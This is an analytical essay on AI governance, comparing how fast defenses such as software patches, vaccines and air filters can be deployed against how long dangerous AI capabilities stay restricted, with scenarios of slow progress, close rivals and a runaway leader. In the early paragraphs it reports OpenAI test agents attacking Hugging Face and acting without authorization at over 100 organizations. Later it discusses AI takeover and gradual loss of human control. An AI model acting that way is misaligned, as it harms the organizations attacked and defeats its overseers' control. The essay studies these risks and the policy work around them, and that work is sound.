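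Automated research matters most, because it could speed up progress inside a laboratory before any product reached the public. Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research work in August 2026, compared with less than 1% in February. The company made these estimates using its own models, and people still supervised the work. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis and other independent researchers had AI agents work on the questions behind two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who wrote the papers rejected both results. Fist and colleagues conclude that there is empirical evidence of progress toward fully automated AI research, but that it's less clear how much this would speed up AI progress or how dangerous it would be.

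The attack on Hugging Face shows a gap in the argument from slow adoption, because slow adoption gives no protection against agents that can reach other people's computers directly from the laboratory. The agents that carried out the attack were being tested at OpenAI, so no hospital, bank or army had to adopt them first. OpenAI has since told more than 100 organizations about unauthorized activity by its agents, though none of these incidents was a catastrophe.

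Even if AI will probably develop gradually, plans still need to cover a sudden transition. Suppose someone is 70% confident that development will be gradual, and thinks a distributed plan would leave a 1% chance of catastrophe in that case, compared with 40% if the transition is sudden. The total chance is 12.7%, and 12 points of that come from the sudden transition, even though this person thinks it is less likely. Lowering the 40% therefore matters far more than improving a plan that already works for a gradual transition.

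Some preparations for a sudden transition have few downsides if it never comes. Fist and colleagues selected their recommendations partly for this reason. Governments could require companies to report how much of their AI research is automated, and could pay for the technology that would let the United States and China verify a slowdown. Neither measure commits a country to a pause or puts one body in charge of AI. Narayanan and Kapoor also favor transparency. But governments would still have to decide who acts, and how quickly, if the reports show that research is speeding up.

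## The conditions under which the approach could work

How quickly governments have to act depends on two lengths of time. W is the time between a dangerous capability's first appearance, usually inside one company, and its wide availability. D is the time people need to deploy a defense against it. Defenders who start when the capability appears finish in time only if D is shorter than W. If someone foresees the capability and defenders start F months before it appears, D only has to be shorter than W + F.

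W differs from one attacker to another. A government that steals the model doesn't wait at all. A criminal group that can rent servers waits for an open-weight model of similar ability, which for hacking takes four to seven months. One person with a home computer waits longer, because the largest open models take a lot of computing power and expertise to run and adapt (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, 2026). Helen Toner writes in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025) that a task needing a world-class computing cluster can often run on a gaming chip only a couple of years later.

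### How long the defenses take

Software is the fastest case. In early 2026, open-source maintainers took an average of two weeks to fix the serious flaws they did fix, and users then had to install the updates. Verizon's 2024 *Data Breach Investigations Report* found that organizations took about 55 days to fix half of the flaws on the US government's list of those attackers had exploited. That makes D about ten weeks, well inside W, though half the systems are still vulnerable at that point. Volunteer projects are far slower. At their pace between May and November 2026, they would need nearly four years to clear the flaws Anthropic had already reported, even if nobody reported any more.

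Vaccines take longer. Scientists published the genome of the Covid virus in January 2020, and that December Britain authorized the first vaccine to have completed large trials. According to Our World in Data, half of the world's people had received a dose by about November 2021, 22 months after the genome was published, but fewer than one in twenty people in low-income countries had. The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, which funds vaccine research, wants to cut the time from genome to authorization to 100 days. If that target were met but the rollout were as slow as it was for Covid, D would still be about 14 months.

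Vaccine makers usually can't start until they have the virus, so they begin only after the attack. If infections doubled every three days, one case would on paper become more cases than there are people within 100 days. If masks and cleaner air slowed the doubling to every 12 days, there would be about 300 cases. A vaccine that takes 100 days is therefore much more useful where people have already installed defenses that slow the spread.

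Air treatment is the slowest of the three. In early 2022, two years into the Covid pandemic, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention found that only 28% of public schools were using high-efficiency filters in classrooms. At that pace, schools would take about five years in total to reach 71%, the coverage that Buterin's measures would need against a disease like the original Covid. Homes and bars would probably take longer, since they have no equivalent of a school board to order filters for them.

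Better AI might speed up research on these defenses without speeding up their delivery much. *Small models, big threats* (2026) warns that public institutions with far more computing power than an attacker could still lose, because using AI to make and release a bioweapon may be much easier than getting a vaccine to a whole population.

### What a head start is worth

Defenders with early access to a model have to finish before its public release, and also before a well-equipped attacker steals it or finds a substitute. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, models this as a race. If the defenders' average deployment time is 1/μ years, the attackers' average time to a substitute is 1/λ years, and the public release comes after τ years, the defenders win with probability

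μ/(μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ)).

The formula assumes each side has a constant monthly chance of finishing. The table uses Commey's baseline for attackers, about 1.05 years, which is assumed, not measured. The deployment times are rounded from those above.

| Defense and average time to deploy | Release after 6 months | After 1 year | After 2 years | Never |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software updates, 2 months | 84% | 86% | 86% | 86% |
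| Vaccines, 2 years | 18% | 26% | 33% | 34% |
| Air treatment, 5 years | 8% | 12% | 16% | 17% |

Keeping the model private for longer soon stops helping, because attackers develop the capability independently. Faster deployment helps more. If vaccine makers and health services cut their deployment time from two years to six months, their chance of success with a one-year window would rise from 26% to 64%.

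Withholding a model can also delay defenders more than well-equipped attackers. In the same baseline, ordinary defenders need 1.43 years to find a substitute. After a year of restriction, a well-equipped attacker has a 61% chance of having one, and a defender has a 50% chance. Releasing the model at the start would therefore have raised the defender's chances more, but it would also have given the capability to casual criminals, who have hardly any other way to get it. Commey doesn't conclude that release is better, and finds that each of the four release policies compared is best under some assumptions.

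### How to keep rivals close without arming everyone

Wide access keeps rivals close to the leader, and it shortens W. Suppose everyone outside the leading company had to wait until the matching defense was in place, while the leader's AI doubled in capability every four months. A ten-week wait for software updates would leave the leader's AI about 1.5 times as capable as everyone else's, a 14-month wait for a vaccine 11 times, and a five-year wait for air treatment about 33,000 times. No balance of power would survive a gap that large, so a distributed plan can't make everyone wait for its slowest defense. Work on that defense has to start years before the capability exists.

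Staged release is the oldest attempt to ease the conflict. OpenAI published GPT-2 in four sizes between February and November 2019. Developers now more often give a limited group access first, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. Either approach delays wide access to a model's capabilities only until another developer publishes an equally capable model.

Toner, a policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, accepts that delay is temporary and asks how people should use it. She calls the gap between the best models and the widely available ones an "adaptation buffer". During the buffer, people know what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare. Her examples include training the operators of power and water systems, building the best models into security software, and stockpiling protective equipment.

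*Superintelligence Strategy* proposed a permanent ban on access to AI that could help terrorists. Toner argues against this because the first model to reach a given ability is expensive, but the cost of matching it then falls quickly. She compares this to a world where a nuclear bomb needed less uranium every year. Inspectors in that world could begin by watching enrichment plants, but eventually they would have to watch anyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains a little uranium. Controls on the newest and largest AI systems don't have this problem, since those systems still need enormous data centers.

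Companies can lengthen a buffer by holding back publication a little longer, or researchers can lengthen it by predicting a capability earlier, which increases F. Toner judged in 2025 that the evidence was already clear enough to start preparing for AI that helps novices make known pathogens. Allison Duettmann's case for decentralized AI, *Multipolar AI is Underrated*, suggests that AI forecasters could open a similar "Design Ahead" window. It also proposes that the US National Security Agency disclose the software flaws it has collected, giving companies time to fix them before publication. That would shorten D without giving anyone a new model.

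The decision to publish could also depend on whether defenders are ready. The framework by Tse and colleagues lists society's resilience as one of four factors that determine a model's risk, and calls for more cautious limits on open models than on closed ones. One of the framework's two sponsors is Z.AI, the Chinese company behind the open GLM models. Support from a leading publisher of open models is encouraging, though its competitors don't have to follow the framework.

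Toner doesn't claim that buffers will be long enough. If several new threats arrive within a few years, along with economic and geopolitical turmoil, she writes, "I don't particularly like our chances." Someone might also find a technique that suddenly makes already-downloaded models much better at hacking, which would leave no buffer. She doesn't expect adaptation to work nearly as well against an AI that tries to take over, because people have no experience of living with machines more capable than themselves.

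### Slow progress, many comparable developers

Suppose AI capability doubles once a year and twenty companies in several countries are close to the frontier. In this scenario, nobody is near dominance, and forecasters can see most dangers years ahead.

The first condition to fail is control over W. If each of the twenty companies has an independent 10% chance of publishing a dangerous model early, the chance that at least one does is 88%, so a plan that relied on all of them to wait would fail. But long warning can make up for a short W if people use it. With five years' notice, schools could install their filters even if the model became available everywhere on the day it was finished. Whether they do depends on who pays, and slow progress makes the spending easy to postpone.

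This is the most favorable scenario for a distributed plan, but people could still lose control gradually. RAND's Benjamin Boudreaux and the mathematician Alvin Moon modeled how this might happen. In Homeland Security Newswire's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?*, Boudreaux describes AI replacing people as decision-makers, joining the groups that decide, or choosing which options people see. He considers the last the most subtle because people don't notice when an option has been left out.

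### Fast progress, close rivals

If capability doubles every month and five companies stay within weeks of one another, power remains balanced among them, at least at first.

Timing is the first condition to fail if AI progress speeds up. If everyone moves four times as fast and the capability gap stays the same, W, the time followers need to close that gap, shrinks from six months to about 45 days. Organizations needed 55 days to install half of their most urgent updates, so even the fastest defense would be late. AI could write the fixes in minutes, but hospitals would still have to test them and restart their machines. Warning time would also shrink, because forecasters would have only months to see several capabilities coming.

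RAND's *Can AGI Rivals Hold Back?* models an agreement to slow down as a game in which two states first decide how closely to oversee their own AI industries, then repeatedly choose whether to comply, race openly or cheat in secret. In this model, inspections deter cheating less as AGI seems to get closer, because there is less time left to punish a cheater.

A deal between two governments could collapse suddenly. Suppose the temptation to cheat is large enough that each government keeps its word only if it values next month at least 90% as much as this one. If both were otherwise patient, they would honor the deal for years. But once either thought there was more than a 10% chance that AGI would arrive within the month and make punishment impossible, it would be better off cheating. Fear of a shared catastrophe would hold it back somewhat, but RAND finds that this fear doesn't deter a state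 that cheats purely to reach AGI first.

The plan could still work in this scenario if the defenses were already in place or if the five companies slowed down together before the last months. Slowing down together is easier because the companies are nearly level, so none of them would give up much of a lead.

### Fast progress, one runaway leader

In the last scenario, one company automates its research, keeps the results private and moves a year ahead of everyone else within a few months. The closeness condition fails first, but the timing condition may look better than ever. W is long because nobody else has the new capabilities, and the public models that outsiders measure may hardly have changed. Someone who tracked only W and D would therefore conclude that the plan was working.

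Rivals have few good ways to respond to a country that pulls ahead in AI. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* argues that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI sites in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons, and that a side that reached superintelligence first could block the attack anyway. In an interview with Luisa Rodriguez, Nikita Lalwani and Sam Winter-Levy agree with Fearon that nuclear weapons would limit what the leader could do. Even a first strike that destroyed 95% of a rival's 300 warheads would leave 15. Lalwani and Winter-Levy concede that a very fast takeoff could create a dangerous period before rivals adapt.

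Frelinger and Mueller (2026), also at RAND, propose a strategy they call AGI Rideout for a country that may not be the first to develop AGI. The country would make its AI industry more resilient and develop ways to counter a rival's AI-enabled weapons as they appear, without trying to win the race. This suits a nuclear power that is months behind. A small country has far fewer resources to carry out the strategy, and a rival that gains power through trade and persuasion may never use the weapons the strategy prepares for.

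### What to watch

The three scenarios call for different responses, so governments need to know which one they are in. The table gives the latest public readings.

| What it tells | Indicator | Latest reading | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time available | Lag of open models at hacking | 4 to 7 months | AISI, July 2026 |
| Speed of repair | Share of reported open-source flaws known to be fixed | 12% | Anthropic, November 2026 |
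| Speed of installation | Time to fix half of the flaws that attackers use | 55 days | Verizon, 2024 |
| Speed of vaccination | Time from genome to a dose for half the world | 22 months | Our World in Data, 2021 |
| Spread of air treatment | US public schools with high-efficiency filters in classrooms | 28% | CDC, early 2022 |
| Closeness of companies | Median time a model stays on top | About 7 weeks | Epoch AI, 2026 |
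| Closeness of countries | Lag of a leading Chinese model | About 8 months | CAISI, May 2026 |
| Automation of research | Share of Anthropic's AI research led by Claude | 26% | Anthropic, August 2026 |

The readings for biology are the oldest, and they come from the last pandemic. Several others that the plan needs don't seem to exist in public at all:

- Nobody outside the companies measures how far their unreleased models are ahead. This is the number that would reveal a runaway leader.
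- Nobody regularly measures W for biological capabilities as AISI does for hacking.
- Nobody knows how long a well-equipped attacker takes to find a substitute for a withheld model. Commey lists this among the things a release decision should rest on.
- Nobody tracks how many power grids, banks and armies depend on the same AI model, so a shared flaw could go unnoticed until someone used it.
- Boudreaux suggests tracking how often people override an AI's recommendation, how much time they have to decide, and how many kinds of decision the AI handles. No government publishes such figures.

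Even if measurements showed that the defense was well deployed, they wouldn't show that it works. Governments could test this with drills, such as having a friendly team attack a hospital group's computer systems after they are updated, or tracing harmless particles through a school while its air filters are running.

### Who decides to fall back on central control

Most failures don't call for a central authority. The responses can escalate, with each step giving somebody more power than the last. If open models trailed the leading models at hacking by less than the ten weeks that repairs take, regulators could require a longer delay for hacking models and leave the rest alone. If one company pulled too far ahead, its own government could order it to share safety methods or give inspectors access. A shared halt to the most dangerous training would come later, and a securing actor would be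 considered only if the halt failed.

The people who would take these steps need to agree on them in advance. RAND ran 26 crisis games between June 2025 and February 2026, in which players responded to AI developments that had outpaced governance. RAND's *Infinite Potential* lists the capabilities and playbooks the players thought they would need. A playbook for this case would specify the reading that triggers each step, who confirms it and how long the step lasts. The states with the most advanced AI would have to confirm a worldwide halt together, since an order from only one of them would look like an attempt to win.

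Governments also need the means to carry out an agreement. RAND's model of restraint suggests that they should first register computing hardware, license developers and audit facilities at home, because a state that can't monitor its own AI industry can't prove to others what that industry is doing. The country that finds these measures most costly limits what all of them can agree to, so its rivals may gain by helping it pay for them.

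Falling back on a central authority too early also has drawbacks. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* points to nuclear non-proliferation, which took decades of diplomacy, continual spending and sometimes military force, even though inspectors could concentrate on enriched uranium. Once an AI model is public, there is no single material like that to track, so a central authority created after publication might be expensive and still fail.

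A harder question is whether such an authority would give its power back. The Roman republic appointed dictators in emergencies for at most six months, and for about three centuries they stepped down. Then Sulla took the office in 82 BC without a time limit. He later resigned, but Julius Caesar became dictator for life in 44 BC. The time limit worked only while other Romans could enforce it, which they could no longer do once a general had an army loyal to himself.

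An AI emergency authority would face the same test with larger stakes. Its orders could lapse after 90 days unless several governments renewed them. Buterin's weekly approvals have the opposite default, since the machines stay off if the signers do nothing. This protects better against a runaway AI but makes it easier for a signer to hold on to power. The authority should also have no advanced AI or armed force of its own, and member states should keep enough chips and weapons to resist it. These limits make it easier to take power back from the authority, but they leave the authority weaker against a determined defector. Each emergency also adds to the risk that the authority never steps down. If that risk were 5% each time, it would reach about 40% over ten emergencies, so a false alarm does harm beyond the months it wastes.

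*Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates*, a RAND paper by Predd, Baker and colleagues (2026), argues that humanity needs two things to benefit from AI: an ecosystem in which people live alongside AI and keep meaningful control over their lives, and a global security architecture stable enough to let them build that ecosystem. Each depends on the other. A central authority might provide stability but destroy people's control over their lives, and a distributed world might preserve that control but be unstable. According to a summary by Yuan (2026), the paper says that neither Washington nor Beijing wants to lose the ability to choose its own course, and this shared interest suggests what the two main rivals might accept.

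That interest gives both countries a reason to agree on a temporary halt and to refuse a permanent ruler. The interest is probably strongest now, while neither knows who would end up in charge. In the runaway scenario, the government that hosts the leader would be the most able to impose central control and would have the least reason to hand it back. RAND recommends tying what each country gets after AGI to how it behaved beforehand, for example by giving each a share of the benefits that it loses if it cheats. Rivals would have to set this up while they can still catch and punish one another, because a country that expects to win within months has little reason to sign.
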